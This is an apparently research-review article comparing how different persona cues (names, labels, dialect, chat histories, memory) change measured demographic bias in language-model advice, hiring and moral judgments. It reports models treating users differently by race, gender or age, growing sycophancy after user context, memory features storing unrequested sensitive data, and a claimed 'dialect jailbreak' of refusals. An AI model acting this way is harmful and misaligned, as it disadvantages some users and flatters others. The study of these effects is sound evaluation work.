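Names and explicit labels agreed fairly well (0.84). Conversation histories agreed less with the other cues (about 0.7), and dialect agreed least (0.49). The three name lists shared almost no names in some groups, yet their correlation was 0.99. The contrast between cue and group was weakest for explicit labels, where the correlation between Black and White users was 0.89.

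Adding ten points to every answer for White users would not change these correlations, so 0.98 does not rule out an average difference between the groups. The correlations also depend on how many answers went into each average. Each name list supplied 100 versions of every question per race, but there was only one dialect version and one version with no cue. Random variation in the dialect answers lowers the dialect correlations, while random variation in the answers without a cue raises all the correlations because it is part of every deviation. The result for conversation histories is more reliable than the one for dialect, since there were as many histories as names.

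In a smaller check, the type of cue made a large difference to GPT-5.2's answers. Tonneau and colleagues ran the model five times on 150 prompts for each task and condition. Depending on the condition, it recommended medical care in 72% to 92% of its answers, and its average suggested salary ranged from $81,700 to $93,600. Repeating the same condition changed these averages far less.

### Does the direction of the bias change?

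To measure bias, Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average outcome for White users. A ratio above 1 means more recommendations to see a doctor, more favorable legal answers or higher salaries for Black users. They calculated this ratio for each cue in each of the nine combinations of task and model.

For race, and also for gender, eight of the nine combinations of task and model had at least two cues with ratios on opposite sides of 1 and 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap. Such ratios clearly differ from each other, but one of them can still be very close to 1. For race in Llama's legal advice, for example, the highest ratio rounded to 1.000. A cue's verdict (favors one group, favors the other, or no difference) differed from the most common verdict for that task and model in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. Dialect differed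 from the most common verdict in six of the nine combinations, and conversation history in five.

Tonneau and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that an audit with a single cue would misstate the direction of the difference in a quarter to a third of cases. They also counted a cue as disagreeing with the majority when it showed no difference and the majority showed one, and the majority may be wrong. Names had extra influence on the majority because three of the seven or eight cues in each comparison were name lists that gave nearly identical results.

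Most of the reversals were small. All the race ratios fell between 0.92 and 1.08, and all the gender ratios between 0.976 and 1.046. For Llama's salary advice, the race ratio ranged from 0.994 to 1.015, so Black users got 0.6% less with one cue and 1.5% more with another. With so many prompts, such differences can be statistically significant, but an auditor might reasonably call both negligible. The cues differed more clearly for OLMo, whose salary suggestions were 8% lower for questions in AAVE, while the highest ratio for any cue was 1.006.

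### Recognizing the group

One explanation is that some cues give the model more information about race than others. Tonneau and colleagues gave each model the same prompts and asked it to classify the user as Black, White or unknown. The table shows how often each model answered "Black" when the prompt contained a cue for a Black user.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
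| Explicit label | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Names (three lists) | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Conversation history (two datasets) | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

The models almost never inferred from an earlier conversation that a user was Black. An evaluator who finds little or no racial difference with this cue can't tell whether the model would treat users fairly when they are clearly identified as Black. But if real users mostly reveal their race this faintly, that result may accurately describe their experience.

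Whether a model recognizes a user's attribute does not fully explain how its answers change. OLMo never classified a user as Black because of AAVE, but its answers differed more between AAVE and standard English than either other model's did. GPT-5.2 recognized names from one list about four times as often as names from another, but the two lists produced almost the same pattern of changes across the three models.

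The classification is also only a rough guide to what happens when a model gives advice. For this task, the models had to look for demographic signals and guess even when the signals were weak. A model might use an association with race without naming it, or name a race when asked but not use it otherwise.

### The language that comes with the cue

A cue also changes the text in ways unrelated to recognizing a group. Adding an earlier conversation lengthened the average prompt from 42 words to between 182 and 288 and made its tone much more positive. The dialect version was as long as the original but had different grammar and vocabulary.

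Tonneau and colleagues summarized such differences with the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which uses sentence and word length to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs. Conversations raised the grade by about five years, while AAVE lowered it by about two-thirds of a year. The type of cue explained 45% of the variation in grade.

They then used regression to estimate how the model's answer to the same question varied with the race in the cue, the race the model inferred, and the reading grade. Reading grade significantly predicted the answer in all nine combinations of task and model, and inferred race did in seven. GPT-5.2 suggested a salary $1,239 higher when it inferred that the user was Black rather than White, while the cued race accounted for only $238. Each additional reading grade lowered GPT-5.2's suggested salary by $254 but raised OLMo's by $400, so the same feature of the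 text can have opposite effects on different models.

The evidence about inferred race is weaker than it appears from these numbers. Models inferred "Black" far more readily from an explicit label than from anything else, so part of the effect may come from the wording of the label. In a further analysis that controlled for length, grammar, sentiment and politeness, inferred race was significant in only four of the nine combinations, none of them with GPT-5.2. For Llama, the original three predictors, which leave out influences such as conversation topic, together explained less than 5% of the variation in each task.

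### Six cues and ten personas

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, with more models and attributes but without dialect. Each of their ten personas had only a gender (three options), a race or ethnicity (four) or an age range (three). They conveyed this attribute through a name or an explicit statement, in either the system prompt or the user's message, or through an earlier conversation written by a person or a language model.

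Seven models answered each of 1,666 questions three times for every combination, and each cue had five variants, such as five names or five conversations. This produced 10,530,786 responses. The tasks included giving advice on medical, legal and other subjects, checking medical claims, judging who was at fault in Reddit disputes, and writing about political issues.

Weeber and colleagues found correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between cues. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results of Tonneau and colleagues or show that the cues are nearly interchangeable, because Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves, not the changes from an answer without a cue. Most models will recommend a doctor for chest pain and not for a mild cold, whoever is asking. These differences between questions raise the correlation even if the cues have different effects.

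Weeber and colleagues checked whether the cues supported the same conclusions. For each cue, they ran 24 tests for differences between personas, one for each combination of eight tasks and three attributes. They used analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than chance would explain, and then compared individual groups.

An explicit statement of the attribute in the user's message produced significant differences in 20 of the 24 tests. Human-written conversations did so in 9, and a name in the system prompt in only 1. At the 1% significance threshold used here, 24 independent tests would produce at least one significant result about a fifth of the time even if names had no effect.

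Two cues often led to different conclusions even when both showed an effect. Human conversations led to significant differences in nine tests, and another cue identified exactly the same differences between groups in only two of them, a different cue each time. In the Reddit task, models agreed with the community's verdict more often for Black personas and less often for White ones when the cue was a conversation, but explicit statements reversed this pattern. The political writing task showed a similar reversal in how negative the texts were.

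### Do explicit labels exaggerate personalization?

Weeber and colleagues suggest that using very explicit cues, which they consider unlike those in most real conversations, may lead researchers to overestimate personalization. They also make the point from the previous section that a model may interpret an explicit mention of race or age as a request to take it into account.

Age provides the best evidence that different signals of the same attribute can lead to different conclusions. Older personas received salary suggestions up to $5,000 higher and recommendations to seek medical care over ten percentage points more often, but only when the prompt stated their age. If older users don't usually state their age before asking for advice, a template that states age would exaggerate how differently the models treat them.

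The comparison of 20 significant results with 9 is weaker evidence, since it counts differences without measuring their size. Each persona's average under each cue came from roughly 10,000 to 50,000 answers, enough to make small effects significant. The tests treated the answers as independent observations, although those for a conversation cue came from only five conversations per persona. If one of the five conversations with Hispanic users was about an unusual subject, its influence could look like an effect of ethnicity. The explicit statements largely avoided this problem because they used the same sentences and changed only the attribute.

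The number of conversations might also explain some of the difference between the studies. Tonneau and colleagues used 50 conversations from each dataset for each combination of race and gender, and with conversation cues, average outcomes for Black and White users were usually close to equal. But Weeber and colleagues also tested age and more ethnic groups, which might contribute to the difference too.

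Human conversations are also an imperfect standard. Weeber and colleagues took theirs from PRISM, which contains conversations about people's values, and excluded any in which users explicitly mentioned their demographics. The remaining conversations therefore represent only users who don't state their demographics. For a user who has told the chatbot their age, an explicit statement of age may be the better test.

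On the Reddit task, an explicit label produced a difference between Black and White personas in the opposite direction from the one conversations produced. "Overestimate" is also the wrong description here, because reducing the size of the difference would not correct its direction.

### Dialect and stated identity

More explicit cues do not always produce larger differences, although the results for names, conversations and labels might suggest that they do. Dialect is the main counterexample. Llama and GPT-5.2 identified Black users far less often from dialect than from an explicit label, but dialect often changed their advice considerably.

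The dialect comparison has no explicitly White reference group. The names and labels each add a memory line for both Black and White users, but Tonneau and colleagues compared AAVE with an unaltered question in standard English. Many Black Americans also write in standard English, so it does not identify a user as White the way a label does. Tonneau and colleagues respond that Llama and OLMo classified nearly all unmarked users as White. This defense doesn't work for GPT-5.2, the newest of the three models, which usually classified them as unknown. The comparison measures how a model responds to AAVE and standard English, and only indirectly how it treats Black and White people.

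In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Irti Haq and Belén Saldías compared dialect with stated identity more directly. They asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B to complete fragments of Wikipedia sentences about race, gender, religion and politics. Some prompts introduced the user as a Black, White or Singaporean sales executive. Others had no introduction, but the instruction was in AAVE, Singlish (colloquial Singaporean English) or standard English.

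Haq and Saldías report that Gemma refused 7.5 percentage points more often when the user claimed to be Black than when the user claimed to be White. The equivalent difference for African American Vernacular English (AAVE) was only 0.6 points. They call the lower refusal rates a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets around the model's safety training.

Their counts support a different interpretation. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals were outright refusals such as "I cannot". In the other 1,705, the model failed to complete the sentence in some other way, for example by asking for the full prompt. It did this 630 times when the user was introduced as Black, 116 times with AAVE and no introduction, and 95 times with standard English and no introduction, out of about 2,200 answers in each case. Removing the introduction therefore reduced these failures, but using AAVE instead of standard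 English did not reduce them further. Only Singlish, with 16 failures, fits the idea that dialect makes the model more compliant. Qwen had no refusals.

Changing "White" to "Black" in the introduction still affected Gemma, mostly by making it more likely to misunderstand an unfinished sentence. It is hard to know how often this would affect someone with an ordinary question. The dialect was also less natural than in the study by Tonneau and colleagues. Haq and Saldías wrote it with a language model's help and checked it against linguistic descriptions instead of recruiting native speakers. They changed only the instruction, which began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", and left the Wikipedia text in standard English.

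Dialect has a more consistent effect when models judge writing. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), all 19 models rated AAVE texts as less professional than standard English texts and their writers as less educated. Eighteen rated the AAVE texts as more toxic, and 16 rated the writers as less intelligent. Such ratings could matter if a company uses a model to screen applications, but a model that rates a user's English as unprofessional won't necessarily give that user worse medical advice.

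Naming the dialect does not always suppress these judgments. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found larger gaps between AAVE and standard English when the prompt named the dialect. Models also associate different dialects with different traits. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found that when models described a potential neighbor, AAVE most increased the use of "shady", while another low-prestige dialect most increased "foreign". An evaluator therefore can't use one dialect to represent all nonstandard English.

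### When the model has to infer the group

Several studies suggest that stating an identity can hide bias, because developers have trained models to be careful with demographic labels. Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ImplicitBBQ* with short stories about two people. In one, a man has trouble remembering the details of a party, and the question is who has a poor memory. Some versions leave out the information needed to answer, so the model should say it doesn't know.

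The explicit versions identify the people with labels such as "old man". The implicit versions call them Person A and Person B and add a characteristic, such as having wrinkles or praying five times a day. Vedula and colleagues collected 140 characteristics and kept the 60 that human annotators reliably associated with a group. No characteristic for race passed this test, so they dropped race.

When the stories left out the answer, eight open-weight models (models that anyone can download) correctly declined to choose in 87% of the explicit cases but only 27% of the implicit ones. Their average bias score, where 0 means no bias and 1 means every answer follows the stereotype, rose from 0.05 to 0.31. The extra fact in the prompt alone does not explain this, because the models declined at least 93% of the time when the fact was neutral, such as owning a blue pen.

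The three commercial models also guessed more often in the implicit versions, but their guesses were much less stereotypical. Claude 4.5 Haiku's bias score rose from 0.02 to 0.10, while the scores of GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell slightly. The large gap between explicit and implicit cues may therefore occur mainly in the open-weight models.

A characteristic differs from a label in meaning as well as explicitness, so it is hard to know why the answers change. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) tried to avoid this problem by keeping the identity the same. The study gave 14 models 100 moral dilemmas involving four people. One version listed each person's gender and group, and another hid the same information in a logic puzzle, with clues such as "A is not a woman."

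The researchers compared each decision with the one the model made without identity information. Hiding the labels in a puzzle increased harmful changes, in which the model switched to the option that was worse for the person, by 4.4 percentage points on average. Beneficial changes increased by only 0.9 points. The shift remained when the researchers counted only cases where the model solved the puzzle, so errors in working out the person's identity did not cause it.

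Shafiei and colleagues conclude that models behave fairly when labels make a prompt look like a fairness test. They argue that if the puzzle used to hide the labels had simply disrupted the models' responses in general, harmful and beneficial changes would both have increased. But solving a difficult puzzle could also make a model harsher for reasons unrelated to identity. A puzzle with an irrelevant solution, such as the color of each person's hat, would test this, but none of the three main conditions included one. Three of the models, including GPT-4o, instead became more favorable when the labels were hidden.

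Both studies show that explicit labels can suppress bias, but the people in them were characters in a story, so they don't show how often this happens when the label describes the user asking for advice. *EduFair-Bench* (2026) is closer to that situation because it tests models as tutors for students from different groups. It found that Llama 3.1 8B showed little bias with explicit labels and more with names, while GPT-5-mini showed the opposite. Changing the cue can therefore make one model look fairer and another less fair.

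### Rewording a persona and adding detail

Even two versions of the same explicit cue may not be interchangeable. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) varied the wording of personas more systematically than the studies of users did. Its results may not apply to user personas, because it studied personas that the model adopts, such as someone with a high tolerance for risk.

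Zhou and colleagues tested 57 attributes on seven pairs of models with seven to nine billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version trained further to follow instructions. The researchers changed one attribute at a time and measured how far the model's preference between two possible answers shifted. They then calculated how much the further training had strengthened or weakened each attribute's effect.

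These patterns were not fully stable across prompts. After a change of wording, multipliers calculated from the new prompt gave better predictions than those reused from the old prompt in all six pairs tested. The improvement was modest, reducing error by an amount equal to about 1% to 4% of the total squared size of the effects. When only the example questions in the prompt changed, the old multipliers often remained useful.

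Here too, a high correlation could be misleading, because the prompts' results matched much more closely on the overall strength of persona effects than on which attributes had the strongest ones. The old and new multipliers had a similarity of 0.97 to 0.99, but this fell to between 0.15 and 0.63 after Zhou and colleagues removed the average shared by both sets.

Adding other information made a much larger difference. When Zhou and colleagues put a single trait into a full personal profile, its effect in the base models was only 2% to 10% as large as when it appeared alone. Brutger and colleagues similarly found smaller effects when people read longer vignettes. The result suggests that a bare template could greatly exaggerate an attribute's influence. But companies do not normally offer base models as chatbots, and the experiment doesn't show whether the effect shrank because of the other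 traits or simply because the text was longer.

### Short answers, older models and American users

Tonneau and colleagues accepted only a yes, a no or a single number as an answer. Weeber and colleagues included one task with longer answers, the political writing, and found significant differences in only 3 of its 18 combinations of cue and attribute. This might mean that short answers exaggerate bias, because a small change in the model's probabilities can turn a yes into a no. But the task had only 166 prompts, and a language model rated the texts only for political stance, so the ratings would not have shown whether one user got a clearer or more helpful text than another.

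The choice of models also limits how far the results apply to current chatbots. Two of the three models Tonneau and colleagues tested are small, and the team turned off GPT-5.2's reasoning to save money. Weeber and colleagues tested only one commercial model, GPT-4o mini from 2024. Shafiei and colleagues found the smallest shifts in the most advanced models and the largest in smaller open-weight ones, so the same differences may not appear in a current commercial product.

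Most of this evidence concerns American categories and English prompts. Weeber and colleagues took their names from North Carolina's voter register, and the same names may suggest different groups in London or Lagos. Vedula and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the choice of country matters. They recruited annotators in India to identify signs of caste, such as the sacred thread that Brahmin men wear. Caste, which the usual American categories leave out, produced the highest average bias of any attribute in the open-weight models.

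## What do real users reveal, and how do models respond?

If different cues lead to different conclusions, evaluators need to know which cues real users give. The evidence comes from conversations that people shared with researchers, either by using a chatbot that records them for research or by donating their ChatGPT history.

### How often do users say who they are?

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak et al., 2024) was an early study of personal information in WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing what they typed. In a sample of English conversations, a commercial detector found personal identifiers in over 70% of queries, including 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code. These figures are a poor measure of how often users describe themselves. Most of the identifiers were names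 of people and organizations, and personal names were most common in stories and role-play, where they may well be fictional. The detector also mistook pieces of code such as "object.id" for web addresses.

Donated chat histories give a better picture of regular use than WildChat, where about 95% of users had only one conversation. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected 825,000 exchanges from 300 people with at least 100 conversations each, in the United States and four European countries. They labeled the messages with GPT-4o, which found personal data in 35% of conversations and 22% of exchanges. Users most often mentioned places, family and friends, health, business projects, and their own views and feelings. Over time, they disclosed more information and more kinds of it.

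In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages from ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They also report what the information was about, and the last column below converts their percentages into shares of all messages.

| Kind of information | Share of messages with personal information | Roughly one message in |
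|---|---|---|
| Job and education | 25.14% | 12 |
| Lifestyle and habits | 18.70% | 15 |
| Physical health or diagnosis | 3.87% | 75 |
| Ethnicity and citizenship | 2.40% | 120 |
| Age | 1.47% | 200 |
| Gender | 0.27% | 1,100 |

The attributes that evaluators most like to vary are therefore among those that users state least often. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because each message seems to have received only one label (the percentages for all twenty categories add up to 100). "I'm a 22-year-old nursing student" might count as education but not as age. Self-reports still fit the general pattern. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarizes a survey in which 277 chatbot users reported often sharing facts about their work or education and rarely sharing their religion or political views.

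*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) notes that real users also often reveal their age or sex indirectly, through pronouns, family roles or workplace details. For example, a user might mention a husband or a grandchild while asking about something else.

Users sometimes state such facts deliberately because they matter to the question. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found personal health information, broadly defined to include diet and exercise, in 21% of 179,057 conversations from the same donation project. Their classification has a separate category for an age, gender or occupation that a user gives as context for a medical question. A template that states an age before a list of symptoms may therefore be fairly realistic, but one that states a race before a question about pay is harder to defend.

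### What memory adds

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from 80 of the American and European donors. Most entries (84%) came directly from what the user had said. Only 4% followed a message with a word such as "remember" or "save", so ChatGPT created almost all of them unasked. Zaman and Hoque likewise found that over 95% of entries in their data followed no request.

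About 28% of the entries that Dash and colleagues examined contained personal data, most often a name or something about the user's economic, social or cultural identity. Fifty-two percent contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure in major career decisions. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not save sensitive data such as race, religion or health unless the user asks, but 7% of the entries contained data in the legally protected categories, mostly about health. "User is a Black male", the line from the weight-loss test, would go against the policy and is probably rare. Entries about a user's job or worries are much more typical.

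A model's memory can also change the facts it stores. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT tended to record temporary symptoms as lasting diagnoses. A user who once asked about a bad headache might be described in later conversations as having migraines, which is a stronger cue than anything the user wrote.

The same template test result could be about right for a product with memory and a huge overestimate for one without it. The median donor in that study had sent 427 messages. If one message in 200 mentions the user's age, this person has mentioned it about twice. A template test might find that stating an age raises the rate of some answer by 10 percentage points. Without memory, the statement affects little more than one request in 200, so the average effect in use is around 0.05 points. If the system saves the age and supplies it with every request, the average effect could approach 10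 points.

### Real conversations before the same question

Kearney and colleagues placed conversations from PRISM before their advice questions. PRISM's participants had reported their age, gender, ethnicity and other characteristics in a survey. The team paired each of the 8,011 conversations with every question about medicine, law, government benefits, politics and pay. They then compared the answers for different groups, controlling for the type of conversation and some other characteristics.

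In some subject areas, answers to more than half of the questions differed significantly between Black and White users, or between women and men. Many of these differences went in opposite directions and partly canceled out, and the consistent ones were smaller. Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary users that they qualified for a benefit, even though the eligibility rules did not mention gender. Both tended to recommend seeing a doctor more often to most non-White groups than to White users. The two models often favored the same groups in medical advice (a correlation of 0.68) but tended to favor opposite ones in legal information (−0.52).

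Kearney and colleagues' choice of questions probably made the models look more sensitive than they would be in ordinary use. From a larger set of medical and legal questions, they kept those on which each model was least certain. This is a sensible way to find an effect, but it resembles the quiz writer's preference for misleading questions.

Most of the Black participants in PRISM came from Africa, so the comparison provides little evidence about Black Americans. Some participants may also have stated their identity during the conversation, and the analysis did not separate these participants from the rest.

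Age is the clearest case in which real conversations and templates show opposite biases. Kearney and colleagues found that models suggested lower salaries and recommended seeing a doctor less often after conversations written by older people. Weeber and colleagues found the reverse when they stated the user's age outright. The two teams used different models, so the type of cue may not be the only reason their results differ. But an evaluator who had only the template result might try to correct a bias in favor of older users when the bias in real conversations is against them.

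### How large are the gaps?

A statistically significant difference may be too small for a user to notice, so Neplenbroek and colleagues measured its size. They used three open-weight models and two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment (whose participants live in India and the United States). They asked 50 questions in each of the five subject areas and averaged the answers.

Where salary suggestions differed significantly, the gap between the two most distinct groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. In the other areas, the average gap ranged from 0.75 percentage points for legal questions to 2.5 for benefits. The largest was 4.9 points, or about two and a half questions out of 50. Individual conversations differed more, by up to $20,000 in suggested salary and 50 percentage points in the other areas.

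With Gemma, the typical difference between two users is $1,500 to $1,700, more than four times the average gap between groups. This is a fairer comparison than one between an average and an extreme. The group gaps were also much smaller than the change from adding any conversation. A template test on an otherwise empty prompt can't detect that change because neither of its versions contains a conversation.

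Even the direction of a small gap may be unreliable. In this study, younger users received slightly lower salary suggestions, while Kearney and colleagues found that older users received lower ones. Both studies used PRISM, but with different models.

### Luxury travel, pets and job searches

To find what did predict the advice, Neplenbroek and colleagues ran a regression that included the user's demographics and each conversation's topic, emotions, politeness, length and reading difficulty, among other features. Topic was usually the best predictor. For Llama's salary advice after Community Alignment conversations, the regression accounted for 78% of the variation. Llama suggested higher salaries to people who had discussed luxury travel and lower ones to people who had mentioned a budget or a job search.

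Some of the other associations are harder to explain. Users who had talked about their pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor. Those who had discussed the plot of *The Handmaid's Tale* or *1984* got more liberal answers to factual questions about politics. After a conversation about abortion, Gemma's legal advice favored the user more, while Qwen's favored the user less.

Most participants in Community Alignment began with a ready-made, randomly assigned opening prompt. The association between discussing luxury travel and the model's advice is therefore good evidence that the conversation itself changed the advice, rather than any greater wealth among people who discuss luxury travel.

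In PRISM, people chose what to talk about, and their choices differed by group. For example, women talked more about travel and cooking, and Black participants talked more about religion. Topic can therefore lead a model to respond differently to different groups without inferring who the user is. This would explain why telling models to ignore the user's characteristics helped only with political questions. A model can follow that instruction perfectly and still suggest a lower salary after a conversation about job hunting.

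All these studies attach a question to an unrelated conversation. Someone who has just planned a luxury holiday doesn't usually go on to ask what a public relations specialist should earn. If the questions had followed naturally, the earlier conversation might have mattered more, because it would have contained relevant facts. The participants were also paid to chat for research, and many had instructions to discuss their values or something controversial.

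### Can a model tell who is writing?

Neplenbroek and colleagues also had Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, predict the demographics of PRISM users from a single conversation. For five of seven characteristics, including age and ethnicity, it scored no better than a baseline that always picks the most common group. It did better on English proficiency and gender, but its score for gender was only 59 out of 100, compared with 50 for the baseline. Kimi predicted too often that users were male, under 35 and native speakers of English.

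A model might hold information about a user that it doesn't state when asked. The researchers checked this in Gemma and Llama with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. Probes that distinguished between two equally common groups scored about 70 at best, compared with about 50 for guessing, so the models' internal activity carried some information about the user, but not much.

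Long chat histories reveal more. Zaman and Garimella gave Llama 3.3 70B their donors' ChatGPT messages after removing those that stated a demographic fact. The model identified 95% of Indian users and 81% of Brazilians, whose Portuguese was an obvious clue. It identified gender correctly for about 76% of users, while guessing "man" every time would have been correct for 66%. For the typical user whose gender it got right, the first 5% of the history was enough, which is about 21 messages for the median donor. An average PRISM conversation has only three or four turns, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

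Llama's mistakes followed a pattern. It treated technical subjects as a sign that the user was male, fluent English as a sign that they were American, and current interests as a sign that they were young. It recognized 89% of the men but only half of the women, and none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. Brunswik suspected that people give some cues too much weight when they stereotype, and Llama seems to do this with programming.

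These errors complicate any comparison between real groups. If a model infers that a Nigerian woman who writes software is an American man, an audit will still count the answers she receives as answers given to Nigerian women. A template with an explicit label would show how the model responds to users labeled as Nigerian women, which could become important if the product starts storing demographics.

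### Sycophancy after two weeks of conversation

Model behavior can vary with more than a user's demographics. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, by Shomik Jain and colleagues, examines how users' history affects whether a model disagrees with them. For two weeks, 38 American college students sent their everyday questions to a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini. Each student's queries, 90 on average, formed one continuous conversation.

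The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all ten posters were in the wrong. Each dilemma ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?", and an answer counted as sycophantic if it did not hint at any wrongdoing. GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with the majority of three human judges in 81.5% of a sample.

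Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, after a student's real conversations, and with a memory profile summarizing those conversations. The changes in the table are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with real conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
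| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

In another condition, the models received random synthetic conversations of the same length that contained nothing about the student. These raised sycophancy by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. For GPT 4.1 Mini and Gemini, the increase was close to that from real conversations, so much of the effect of real conversations may come from the length of the context rather than from information about the user.

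The memory profiles had the largest effects, but Jain and colleagues supplied them with an instruction to personalize the answer. That instruction may have made the models more agreeable regardless of what the profile contained. Llama's results are less reliable than the other models' because it produced gibberish after 38% of the real histories and 55% of the synthetic ones, and the researchers had to exclude those responses. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, shows that a model can read a user's history without becoming more sycophantic. Even without context, though, 41% of its answers failed to suggest any wrongdoing.

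The students' gender and political views made no significant difference to how much context changed the answers, although most histories revealed the student's gender. A sample of 38 is too small to rule out modest effects. But varying only the user's gender in a template would probably have shown little effect here, and would not have revealed a 45-point increase in Gemini's sycophancy.

Template personas may exaggerate sycophancy in political explanations. Context alone did not bring these explanations significantly closer to a student's views. However, they were a quarter to half a point closer on a four-point scale when the model could infer those views very accurately than when it couldn't infer them at all. Claude's guesses were at least somewhat accurate for 45% of the students and GPT 4.1 Mini's for 71%. A persona that says "I am a liberal" always gives the model this knowledge, so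 it measures sycophancy toward users whose views the model knows and overstates average sycophancy toward other users.

### Five days with a personalized model

Users may also change what they reveal once a model starts to retain it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbot versions, and 992 of them completed five daily conversations about relationships. One version received summaries of earlier sessions, another received a profile based on a long survey, and the third received no prior information about the user.

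Most outcomes did not depend on personalization. Participants felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful as the days passed, about equally in all three groups. Those with a personalized chatbot did not report more intimate conversations. In an exploratory analysis of the messages, the number of personal disclosures rose in every group, but about 60% faster per session with the version that remembered earlier sessions. That group averaged 3.34 disclosures per session and the control group 3.04, a difference that narrowly missed significance.

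If the difference is real, memory leads users to share information they otherwise wouldn't. A persona based on a person's first conversation will then leave out more and more of the information the model has about them.

On the first day, participants with the memory version were also less inclined to take its advice than the control group, even though it had nothing to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues point out that it already had instructions on how to personalize. Together with the memory profiles in the sycophancy study, this suggests that evaluators should treat the instructions that come with a persona as part of what they are testing. The same biography may have a different effect when it comes with "use this to tailor your advice" than when it comes with "this may or may not be relevant".

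The study measured people's reactions and did not compare how the chatbot treated different groups. The researchers also assigned the topics and told the model not to speculate about the user beyond the facts provided, so the experiment could not show what happens when a model acts on its own guesses.

### Do users tell the model enough to get safe advice?

Personalization sometimes protects people, such as the user whose intestinal surgery made heavy exercise dangerous. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested whether vulnerable users would get safer advice if their prompts included the facts people are likely to mention.

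Researchers asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money, based on Reddit posts. Professionals in each field invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, each described by 14 facts such as income, debt and health. OpenAI's o3 then rated the answers for safety on a seven-point scale. Without information about the user, it rated them at about 5, or "safe", but given the profile of a highly vulnerable client, it rated the same answers at about 3, or "somewhat unsafe".

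The researchers then added one, three or five facts from the profile to the question. For each subject, they asked 100 regular users of language models which facts they would most likely mention, and ten professionals which mattered most for safe advice. With five facts in the prompt, the rating for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating from a judge who didn't know the client.

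It made no significant difference whether users or professionals had chosen the facts, which is not very surprising, since the two lists were nearly the same. On average, 4.5 of the top five facts matched for health and 3.75 for money. People seem to know what is relevant, at least when they choose from a list. They may mention less when they are worried and typing quickly, and Kempermann and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only what people say they would disclose. They also did not check o3's ratings against human experts' ratings, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than the exact scores.

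The remaining gap may exist because the models lacked the other nine facts, or because they had enough information and failed to use it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, since no prompt contained more than five facts. Testing the models with the whole profile in the prompt would help separate them. If the advice then became safe, the remedy would be for the model to ask more questions or remember more, but if it stayed unsafe, a more complete persona would only make the failure easier to see.

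## Does a realistic task around the persona change the result?

An evaluator can also keep the persona fixed and change the rest of the prompt, such as the background material, the instructions or the answer format. The most detailed experiment of this kind is about job applicants, so the attributes describe the person the model is judging, not the user.

### Hiring for a named company

Earlier studies had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed nearly all racial and gender gaps from language models' hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such an instruction still worked in a more realistic prompt. They gave models real résumés from information technology workers, changed only the name and pronouns, and asked for a yes-or-no decision on interviewing the candidate.

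The basic prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, the shortest of which reminded the model that discrimination is illegal. The realistic prompt kept the instruction and added the employer's name (Meta), the job's locations and a long description of company culture from Meta's careers page. The table averages the results over the four instructions. The gap is the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for White candidates, in percentage points.

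| Model | Gap, basic prompt | Gap, Meta prompt | Candidates accepted, basic | Candidates accepted, Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 87% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 86% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 84% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 80% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 75% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 93% | 83% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 95% | 80% |

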